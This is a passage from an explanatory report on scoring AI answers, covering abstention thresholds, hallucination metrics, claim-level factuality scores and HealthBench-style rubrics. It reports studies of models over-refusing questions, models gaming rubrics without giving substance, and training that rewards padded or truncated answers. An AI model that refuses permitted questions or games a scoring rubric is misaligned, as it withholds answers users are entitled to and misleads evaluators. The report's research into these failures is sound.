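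| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score on the ordinary test (the first column of scores), so a developer who cares about accuracy would leave it out. With open rubrics, the check raises every score.

But the second column shows that a hidden penalty also makes the check worthwhile. Most of the reward for caution comes from the penalty itself, whether or not the model knows about it. The third column isn't directly comparable with the others. Abstaining is pointless when there is no penalty, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

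The advantage of stating the rule is clearer in the scores without the check. Telling the models about the one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 that there was no penalty also helped, raising its accuracy from 37% to 46% because it stopped withholding answers.

The models did much worse with heavier penalties. Without the check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. At a threshold of 0.75, a model scores zero if three-quarters of the answers it gives are right, because one mistake cancels out three correct answers. The models therefore answered many questions on which they were less reliable than the rule required. In all but one comparison, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too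 often.

### One extra line

A model can abstain more often without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished between the two in 12 versions of small open models. These had 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading commercial models.

Moon used the rule from the Nature paper and added one line to some of the questions: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

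The abstention rate was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other open models, and four of them abstained on 38% to 66% of questions when given the same line. Their rates rose by at most 3.4 points as the threshold increased.

The wording of the rule had a much bigger effect than the number in it. At the same threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence that told the models they could abstain, without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

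Moon also checked whether the models' decisions to answer were consistent across thresholds. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 shouldn't answer it at 0.9, unless the instruction itself has changed the model's confidence. Without the extra line, the models were inconsistent on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one was inconsistent on 40%.

These failures could come from poor estimates of an answer's reliability, or from not applying the threshold. Moon therefore gave the models a proposed answer and the probability that it was correct. If that probability is 0.7, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better at this, but how often they abstained on ordinary questions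 still hardly changed with the threshold.

The frontier models in the Nature study did respond to the threshold, and in three families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more to a stated probability, so these results can't be applied directly to the best current models. The study's main lesson for examiners is that an abstention rate measured at only one threshold can't show whether a model is following the rule.

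### Too cautious at one threshold, too bold at another

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a clearer response to stated thresholds. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers and an option to abstain, then varied the threshold from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose.

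GPT-4o was far too cautious, though. On questions it had an estimated 80% chance of getting right, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only about 46%. Moon reports that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A model that followed the rule would never abstain at that threshold, because the most likely of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right.

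The same instruction had little effect on another model, Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

They also showed that Gemma's abstentions depended on an internal signal of confidence. Artificially strengthening or weakening this signal moved the model's abstention rate between 7% and 66.5%. So a model may have some information about how reliable its answers are and still not compare it correctly with the number in the question.

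The size of a stated penalty can also matter little. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Under this scoring, the model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. Whenever it abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see what it had withheld.

With these payoffs, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of the answers that would have been wrong. When the researchers raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, the threshold for answering rose above 99%, but the model still withheld only 47% of its wrong answers. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40, it withheld 78%. Because no answer could earn more than 1 point, the model should then have abstained every time, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right.

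Zong and colleagues got better results when they kept the original payoffs and added a list of principles to the prompt, such as not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. Under the payoffs in the prompt, that averages about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 for always abstaining.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

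A developer could also train a model to respond to the threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (October 2026) tried this with the open model Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained the model with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and mainly tested it with 0.65 and 0.85 to see whether it had learned a general rule.

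Before training, the model answered 79% of the trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and got 43% of its answers wrong. All four versions of the training made it more selective, but only one scored slightly higher than it would have by always abstaining. The researchers had expected three changes to the method to help, but the results varied too much between repeated runs to show that any of them did. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about two percentage points. The reduction was similar in a version trained with the same penalty throughout.

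The method may be part of the difficulty, because it compares each reply's score with the average of the other replies to the same question. Terven and colleagues gave 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which rewards the same choices as Kalai's rule. If no reply abstains, raising the threshold *t* lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't change the comparisons. The model can therefore learn directly about the penalty only when at least one reply abstains.

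Moon trained an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 by showing it when to answer and when to abstain. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but that share rose to more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question. The model had evidently learned to abstain in response to particular wording.

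### Leaving the decision to something else

A system can apply the threshold outside the model. A separate component estimates the probability that an answer is right, and an ordinary program shows the answer only if the estimate is above *t*. Raising the threshold can therefore never lead to more answers.

Terven and colleagues trained such a selector to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. They compared it with a simpler filter, which prompted the original model to judge whether its answer was true and then adjusted the result to match how often the model had been right. On TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to more questions than the filter did (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of those answers were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%).

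The improvement only partly carried over to NQ-Open, a set of questions based on real searches. The selector still beat the filter on average, but 43% of the answers it showed were marked wrong, and it scored lower than always abstaining would have. Some of these answers may have been correct, because the main results counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed one. After correcting the labels for a sample of answers, the researchers still found no clear advantage over always abstaining.

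Moon had similar trouble with a filter for the small models. The filter did well at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon adjusted it using questions from the test itself. When Moon adjusted it on TriviaQA and used it on less well-known facts, it let through too many answers at a threshold of 0.75, and the score was lower than always abstaining would have earned. A developer using such a filter therefore needs to adjust it on questions that have known answers and resemble what users will ask.

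### What a "hallucination rate" measures

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a widely cited test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score, now called the Net Score, runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for declining to answer. A score of zero means the model gave as many right answers as wrong ones, so the break-even confidence is 50%.

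The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The name can be misread as the share of a model's answers that are false.

Two invented models, each with 100 questions, show how misleading the name can be.

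| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 80 |
| Model Y | 10 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 47% | 1 |

Model X has the worst possible hallucination rate, but a reader could trust one of its answers far more than one of Model Y's.

At its launch in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* reported that GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Out of every hundred questions, GPT-5 therefore answered about 49 wrongly (81% of the 61 it did not answer correctly) and scored roughly −10. Grok 4 answered about 39 wrongly and scored close to zero. Only three of the leading models at the time scored above zero.

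Later models score much higher. On a more recent leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra came first with a score of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and had the highest accuracy, at 67%. To get that score, it must have given wrong answers to about 24 questions in every hundred. That makes its hallucination rate about 73%, meaning that when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining.

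A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. The lowest rate on the same leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell, so scores from before then aren't comparable with later ones.

### Models that refuse too much

A model can avoid every error by refusing every question, and a simple instruction can make it refuse most of them. Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, without mentioning any penalty. A small Llama model then answered only 0.2% of the questions. GPT-5 mini answered 29% and refused more than half of the questions it would have got right.

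Whether this is too much caution depends on how serious an error is. The first prompt mentioned no penalty, while the full I-CALM prompt announced a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining. The table uses the study's figures for GPT-5 mini to show how many points per 100 questions the answers to each prompt would earn under three penalties. The answers stay the same under each penalty, and abstaining earns no points.

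| Penalty for a wrong answer | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | Full I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | −24 |

With no penalty, the cautious version scores much worse. With a penalty of 1 the versions tie, and with a penalty of 3 only the cautious version beats always abstaining. So the number of correct answers a model withholds is, by itself, a poor measure of overcaution. If the confidence threshold for answering is 90%, a model should withhold every answer it is 60% sure of, even though most of them are right.

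An examiner can check whether a model is too cautious by asking for its best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, and comparing the accuracy of those guesses with the threshold. If the threshold is 75% and the withheld answers are right 85% of the time, the model is too cautious. If the answers it chose to give are right only 60% of the time, it is too bold. Averages can hide mistakes in both directions, but this comparison is much more informative than the abstention rate.

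Examiners should publish results on the penalty scale, even if they describe the rule to the model as a credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns credit and the threshold is 0.9, a model that refuses every question scores 90% and a perfect one scores 100%, so a useless model looks almost as good as an ideal one. On the penalty scale, the same models score 0 and 1. Examiners should also report accuracy with no penalty, which shows what share of the questions a model can answer correctly when it has no reason to abstain.

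### Choosing the penalty

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a hallucination about how many people a lift can carry. The right penalty may differ between two users who ask the same question. A fixed penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience, is too harsh for someone who wants ideas to check and too lenient for someone who will act on the answer without checking it.

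With open rubrics, examiners don't have to settle on one threshold. They can test a model at several, and the choice can be somewhat arbitrary as long as each question states its threshold. A hospital could then look at the results for 0.9, and a quiz writer could look at those for 0.

Stating a threshold works well in a test, but people who use chatbots hardly ever state one. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and carry on guessing otherwise, like a student who stops bluffing only in exams with negative marking. A company can put a threshold in its chatbot's standing instructions, but the tests of smaller models suggest that it should check whether the number has any effect. Developers need to test models both with and without a stated threshold, and to score the questions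 without one using a penalty that fits the intended use.

The rule also penalises all errors equally. A date that is one year out loses as many points as an invented court case, and "probably 1919" has to count as either an answer or an abstention. The problem is worse for longer answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their framework can handle a request for a biography by counting the whole response as an error if it contains any falsehood. A biography with one wrong date would then score the same as one that is false throughout, so they add that it would be natural to consider the number of errors.

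## Scoring long AI answers that mix true and false statements

Researchers have mostly scored long AI answers by checking each claim, or by having a language model, called a grader model, score them against a rubric of criteria worth different numbers of points. Even an answer of a few words can be partly right and partly wrong, so test designers need a rule for short answers too.

### A right name beside a wrong one

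Every SimpleQA question has a single correct answer. A grader model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and grades the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) prints the grader's full instruction. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia and Sasha" is correct and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect. The British list rule would still give the second reply one mark out of two, but SimpleQA gives it the same grade as a reply that Obama has no children.

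An answer that includes a wrong name is marked incorrect even if the model hedges. Another question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a model that names him but adds that it thinks van Dijk also scored, though it isn't sure, is marked incorrect. An incomplete or vague answer can be marked "not attempted" instead. A model gets that mark if it names Malia Obama but admits it isn't sure about the other daughter, or if it replies "around 100k" when the reference answer is 120k. A plain "100k" is incorrect. On a test that penalises errors, a model can therefore avoid some penalties by being vague, but it can't earn marks that way.

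The grader is unlikely to catch errors that don't contradict the reference answer. For example, one sample reply that the instruction labels correct adds the daughters' birth dates. The dates are right, but they aren't in the reference answer, so a grader could spot a wrong one only from its own knowledge. *Cortex* (2026) uses a stricter instruction, which makes a reply incorrect if it "adds a false claim", but its grader gets no extra information for checking such claims. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is more lenient about hedging. If a model lists several possible answers without committing to one, the grader treats the question as not attempted, whereas under the original instruction the reply would be incorrect.

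Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader model about only two. Grading was easy because they had rejected any question with more than one possible answer. A request to describe someone's life has no single reference answer for a grader model to check against.

### The share of claims that are true

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the percentage that a chosen source supports. It scores facts rather than sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

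Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and paid annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

Facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that models begin with widely known facts, such as someone's nationality, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. A model could therefore raise its score by stopping early. FActScore measures only precision, and it leaves out the biographies that a model declines to write (14% for ChatGPT). A model could score 100% by writing one correct sentence about each person it knew well and declining the rest.

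Min and colleagues also assume that every fact is equally important, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumption.

### A target number of facts

A 2024 method called SAFE checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia and adds a measure of recall. Since nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain, its designers set a target of *K* facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopt the same score, F1@K. If an answer makes *n* claims and the search results support *S* of them, then:

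- **Precision:** *P* = *S*/*n*
- **Recall:** *R* = *S*/*K*, with a maximum of 1
- **F1@K:** 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if no claim has support

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two, so an answer scores well only if both are high.

The earlier example had a long script with seven true statements out of ten and a short one with three out of three. With *K* = 8, the long script has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 7/8, so its F1@K is 0.78. The short script has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 3/8, so its F1@K is 0.55. The long script ranks higher here, but the order depends on the choice of *K*.

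| Target *K* | Long script | Short script |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

An examiner will prefer the short script if they expect four facts or fewer, and the long one otherwise. Song and colleagues set this expected number, *K*, to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to similar questions. This is practical, but a concise model needs more facts to get the same score if the other models in the test are wordy.

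F1@K also implies a break-even confidence, above which adding a claim raises the expected score. Below the target, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*n* + *K*). Adding a claim with a probability *p* of being true increases the numerator by 2*p* on average and the denominator by 1, so the expected score rises if *p* is greater than *S*/(*n* + *K*), which is half the current score. The writer of the short script, who scored 0.55, would therefore gain from adding any claim they were more than 27% sure of. Once an answer reaches the target, recall can't rise any further, and an extra claim helps only if its probability of being true is higher than roughly the share of the answer's existing claims that are true. Training a model on F1@K would therefore reward guessing until it reached *K* facts and being much more careful after that.

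Wei and colleagues noticed a similar flaw in the F-score they report for SimpleQA, which is also a harmonic mean. They point out that, to maximise its score, a model should always guess when its answer has at least a 50% chance of being right. The exact threshold is lower, at half the model's current score. GPT-4o scored 38.4%, so guessing would have raised its expected score even when an answer had only a 20% chance of being right.

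Still, F1@K deals fairly well with the main objection from the Hastings essays, that penalties favour people who write less. One hypothetical student there made 40 claims with 90% accuracy, and the other made eight with 95%. Both would score about 0.95 with *K* = 8, but with *K* = 40 the first would score 0.90 and the second 0.32.

### Unsupported claims are not always false

Claim-by-claim scores depend on how a model divides the text. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a remark about a museum into four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A writer could gain credit several times for one fact or lose credit several times for one mistake. SAFE also extracted claims that don't need checking, such as "3.2 is a number", and opinions, which can't be checked.

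VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and uses the surrounding sentences to identify what words like "he" refer to. Three human raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

Checking the claims was harder. Annotators compared 320 claims with Google results, which supported 176 and contradicted only nine. For the other 135, the results neither confirmed nor ruled out the whole claim. VeriScore labels both of the last two groups "unsupported", so the annotators couldn't settle 94% of the unsupported claims in this sample. Many of these may have been false, since the things a model makes up often don't appear on the web. But penalising every unsupported claim would also penalise true statements about obscure subjects. Teachers marking school essays rarely have this problem, because they usually know the subject and can look up the rest.

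Most of the work since then has made the method faster or cheaper without changing the basic rule. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore. Chen and colleagues ran the steps in parallel, which cut the time for checking one answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore's version of F1@K, with GPT-5 to check the claims.

Chen and colleagues call *K* "semi-arbitrary" and instead report precision and the number of supported claims separately. They also object that recall can exceed 1, although the published formula prevents this. Their main criticism, about *K*, is sound, because in the table above the choice of *K* can decide which answer scores higher.

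### What happens when training rewards precision

Developers also use these scores to train models, and training reinforces any easy way to raise the score. Chen and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for precision learns to write much shorter answers, because stating one correct fact is far easier than stating 50 in a row.

One of their experiments supports this. They had a small Llama model write ten answers to each training question, then trained it to imitate the answer with the highest precision. The model's precision rose by about 11 percentage points, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

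They got a different result with reinforcement learning. The table compares four versions of the model. The last column reports another model's choices between each version's answers and the original model's.

| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
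| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

With precision as the only reward, the model gave more correct facts than before, possibly because the formula favoured longer answers. To avoid dividing by zero, Chen and colleagues divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with a single true claim therefore scores only 1/2, while one with ten true claims scores 10/11. A reward for pure precision, without the added one, might have led to shorter answers.

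The model learned another shortcut instead, adding true but less relevant statements like those in the reply about Leon Wildes. A reward for the number of facts made this worse, because precision and detail both improved but the judge rated the answers even lower. Only the reward for relevance solved the problem, and it lowered precision by less than two points.

No humans checked these results, so they depend on how well the automatic scorer and the judge work. Even so, training on precision alone would be hard to defend when one method produced short answers and the other produced padded ones.

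*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both precision and recall. It measures recall against a checklist for each question, made up of correct facts that the original model could already state. This is a better target than a fixed *K* because the model can reach it without guessing.

### HealthBench and negative points

An examiner who cares which claims are wrong has to weight them instead of just counting them. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test in which 262 doctors from 60 countries decided what each answer should contain and what it should avoid. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, describes 5,000 realistic conversations about health and more than 48,000 criteria. The doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a criterion can be worth from −10 to 10 points.

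The grader model marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available.

Inspect Evals illustrates this with an example about a woman who has type 2 diabetes and is nervous about starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer with all four good points and neither fault scores 22/22, or 1. If it also invents clinical information, it scores 14/22, or 0.64. An answer that invents clinical information and meets no other criterion scores −8/22, or −0.36.

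Single answers can therefore have negative scores, but the test raises a negative overall average to zero, which can hide how badly a model did. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. Its average before this adjustment may have been below zero, which would mean that its answers lost more points for faults than they earned.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard, but doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Changing the grader can also change the scores. When Inspect Evals repeated part of the test with GPT-4o mini as the grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.21 on the hard set, compared with 0.02 in the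 original study, and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.51 on the full test instead of 0.60. The repeat used only 250 conversations, but the standard errors were about 0.02, so chance alone can't explain these differences.

### Long answers and current scores

In OpenAI's 2025 chart, o3 had the highest score, 59.8%, while doctors who wrote answers without AI scored 13%. The gap is partly due to the criteria, of which 39% concern completeness and 33% accuracy, according to Inspect Evals. A busy doctor may well write a short answer that is correct but omits many of the listed points.

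A model can meet more criteria by writing more, so newer results are adjusted for length. LLM Reference's *HealthBench*, a page that tracks published results, listed a top adjusted score of 57.0 in June 2026. The earlier figure for o3 had no adjustment, so the lower score doesn't mean models had got worse.

OpenAI has also released *HealthBench Professional*, based on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work. At least three doctors write and review the criteria for each example. GPT-5.6 Sol led with an adjusted score of 60.5 in July 2026, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, but stronger models have come out since.

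### A dangerous sentence in a helpful answer

An answer can score highly on HealthBench and still contain a dangerous mistake. Suppose a parent asks how to care for an eight-month-old with a cough. An invented rubric gives 4 points for each of ten helpful pieces of advice, such as offering plenty of fluids and knowing when to call a doctor. It takes off 10 points for recommending honey, which can cause botulism, a rare but serious illness, in babies under one. An answer that includes all ten pieces of advice but also recommends honey would still score 30 out of 40.

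Answer A includes all ten helpful points but also recommends honey, so it scores (40 − 10)/40, or 0.75. Answer B includes only five of the points but contains nothing dangerous, so it scores 20/40, or 0.50. Answer A scores higher, although a parent who follows it could seriously harm the baby.

Answer B would rank first only if the penalty were more than 20 points, twice the largest that HealthBench allows. The same penalty also has less effect as the rubric gets longer. Ten points are half of the maximum score when 20 positive points are available, but a tenth when 100 are. A doctor who adds criteria for helpful content therefore reduces the effect of every dangerous statement on the score, probably without intending to.

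### Rubrics written by models

Hiring doctors to write criteria is expensive, so developers increasingly have models write them. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) generated more than 1.1 million criteria for training a model, and 26% of them carried negative points. The trained model scored 41.5 on HealthBench, compared with 35.8 for one trained to imitate reference answers to the same questions. Rubrics seem to have helped, but the study had no version without negative points, so we can't tell from it whether the penalties did.

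Model-written rubrics don't always rank answers the way experts' rubrics do. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of rubric to rank the same answers to 700 questions about health, finance, law and research. When GPT-5.2 wrote the rubrics, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.43. With a smaller model trained specifically to write rubrics, it reached 0.46. A model trained on rubrics from either source could learn to score well without writing answers that an expert would prefer.

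### Poor answers that meet the criteria

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, call this "rubric hacking" and give an example. A user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, which lists thousands. A model-written rubric gives points for listing all the companies, describing their strategies and organising the information clearly. The answer that passes describes Apple and Amazon in a few phrases each and is presented as a company-by-company overview.

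The rubric was poor because it gave points for an impossible task, but the grader was also partly at fault. An answer about Apple and Amazon doesn't list every company on NASDAQ, so a careful grader would not have awarded those points.

Fu and colleagues suggest asking a model to write criteria from five points of view, including those of a user, an expert in the field and a teacher. For the NASDAQ question, this produced criteria such as admitting that the task is impractical, proposing a method and avoiding unverifiable claims. Across three tests, scoring with these rubrics identified the best of two or more answers 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points more often than the best alternative did.

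But the example answer that passes the improved rubric doesn't analyse a single company. It says that a good reply would limit its scope, choose some companies and study their annual reports, then lists topics such as acquisitions and risks. Perry would have called this bull. The criteria rewarded caution and a sensible framework, and the model could provide both without any facts.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, look for such gaps before using a rubric. They ask a model to write deliberately bad answers whose faults the rubric might miss, and another answer meant to satisfy every criterion. A separate model, which sees only the question and an answer, lists what is wrong or missing. They turn these faults into new criteria and delete any criterion that an evasive answer could meet. The finished rubrics ranked answers more like expert-written rubrics did, with 9% better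 agreement than the next best method. The team works for Handshake AI, a data vendor, so it has a commercial interest in good results.

Another of its filters could remove useful criteria. It deletes a criterion if a weaker model's answers meet it clearly more often than a stronger model's. Such a criterion usually rewards the wrong thing. But if the stronger model's answers confidently recommend a wrong dose and the weaker model's only advise asking a doctor, the filter could delete the criterion that catches the mistake.

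### Criteria that affect each other

A model grading an answer can judge each criterion separately or all at once, which takes much less compute. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds that a model's decision about one criterion often depends on which others are judged with it. Even reordering the criteria can reverse a decision.

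With Qwen3-32B as the grader, the two methods agreed on 89% of individual decisions, but they agreed on every criterion for only 36% of HealthBench answers because each answer had up to ten criteria. The differences weren't random, since the models gave the same decision at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task. A different decision about a dangerous statement can change the score a lot.

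The researchers trained graders to give the same decisions in both settings. This helped the smaller models on HealthBench but not Qwen3-32B, whose agreement fell slightly. It is simpler to ask the grader about each criterion separately, as Inspect Evals does, but this takes perhaps 10 to 20 calls per conversation. An examiner could save money by judging the minor criteria together and only the serious ones separately.

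### Making serious errors count for more

The most familiar remedy for the honey problem is to give serious criteria more weight. Tkachenko and colleagues use 5 points for critical criteria, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones. Suppose each of the ten helpful points about the baby's cough is minor and recommending honey loses 5 points. Answer A (10 − 5 out of 10) and Answer B (5 out of 10) then both score 0.5. If the examiner adds one more minor point that only Answer A includes, the dangerous answer scores higher again. Severity weights reduce the problem, but enough minor points can still outweigh any fixed penalty.

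Tkachenko and colleagues also use only positive weights, which makes dangerous statements harder to handle. They could award 5 points for not recommending honey, but an evasive answer would meet that criterion, so their filter might delete the criterion. If they instead awarded the points for warning parents about honey, an answer that recommends honey would score no lower on that criterion than one that never mentions it. Deducting points for recommending honey, while also giving credit for the warning, separates answers that warn against honey, never mention it, or recommend it.

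### Errors that override the total

An examiner can instead give a dangerous answer zero, or limit its score to 0.3, whatever else it contains. Answer A would then rank below Answer B however many minor points the rubric had. AQA similarly limits a science answer with a contradiction to five marks out of six, a far milder penalty.

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) point out in *ExecRubrics* that a weighted sum can't express such a rule. It also can't make one criterion depend on another. In their method, a model turns a rubric into a short computer program, which can include conditions. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can reward alternatives to penicillin and penalise an answer that recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning.

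The programs ran up to 192 times faster than a grader model, but on HealthBench they were hardly better than chance. The best one picked the better of two answers 53% of the time, compared with 52% for a grader using the ordinary rubric and 64% for GPT-5.5 without a rubric. On a test of argument quality, the best program reached 91%. Dhole and colleagues translated only a few general criteria for each test, not the doctors' criteria for each HealthBench conversation, so they haven't shown whether an override would catch dangerous medical advice.

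Programs can also be easy to fool. A check for the word "amoxicillin" could penalise an answer that tells the patient to avoid the drug, and miss one that recommends it under a brand name. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to satisfy such checks without giving a good answer. It would be safer to have a grader model or a doctor decide whether the answer makes the dangerous statement, and use the program only to calculate the score.

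Overrides also make the grader's mistakes affect scores more. Suppose the grader wrongly reports honey in 3% of safe answers. Under the original rubric, each of those answers loses 0.25, so the average for safe answers falls by less than 0.01. If a report of honey sets the score to zero, an otherwise perfect set of answers loses 0.03 on average. With five overriding criteria and independent mistakes at the same rate, 14% of safe answers would get zero. An examiner should therefore reserve overrides for a few errors that could seriously hurt someone, and have a person check an answer before it gets a zero.

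### Separate figures

Examiners can report helpful points and dangerous errors separately, so that they don't have to decide how many helpful points make up for a dangerous error. For the cough question, they could report that Answer A included all ten helpful points and one dangerous error, and that Answer B included five helpful points and no dangerous errors. A hospital could then reject any model that made more than a certain number of dangerous errors per thousand answers, and choose the most helpful of the rest. For a biography, examiners could report precision, the number of relevant true claims and the number of serious errors.

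This is harder to use in training, where each answer needs a single reward. A developer could withhold the reward from any answer with a dangerous error and otherwise use a mixture of precision and relevance, as Chen and colleagues did. Some answers would lose their reward because of grader mistakes, but over thousands of answers this should do less harm than regularly rewarding dangerous advice.

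Separate figures also depend on a reliable grader. HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version of the test, covers 34 important behaviours on which doctors strongly agreed, so its error rate is close to a count of serious failures. In the original study, o1 had an error rate of 8%. When Inspect Evals repeated the test on 250 conversations with GPT-4o mini as the grader, the rate was 20%. Doctors would need to read the answers the two graders disagreed on to find out which rate was more accurate.

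## Mathematical proofs, where one false step can void the rest

Unlike a wrong date in a biography, one wrong step in a proof can invalidate the whole thing. A well-known false proof that 2 = 1 starts with two equal nonzero numbers, *a* = *b*.

1. Multiply both sides by *a*: *a*² = *ab*
2. Subtract *b*²: *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*²
3. Factorise: (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*)
4. Divide by *a* − *b*: *a* + *b* = *b*
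5. Replace *a* with *b*: 2*b* = *b*
6. Divide by *b*: 2 = 1

Step 4 divides by zero, because *a* − *b* = 0. The other steps each follow from the line before, so a marker who gave one mark per valid step would award five out of six to a proof of a false statement.

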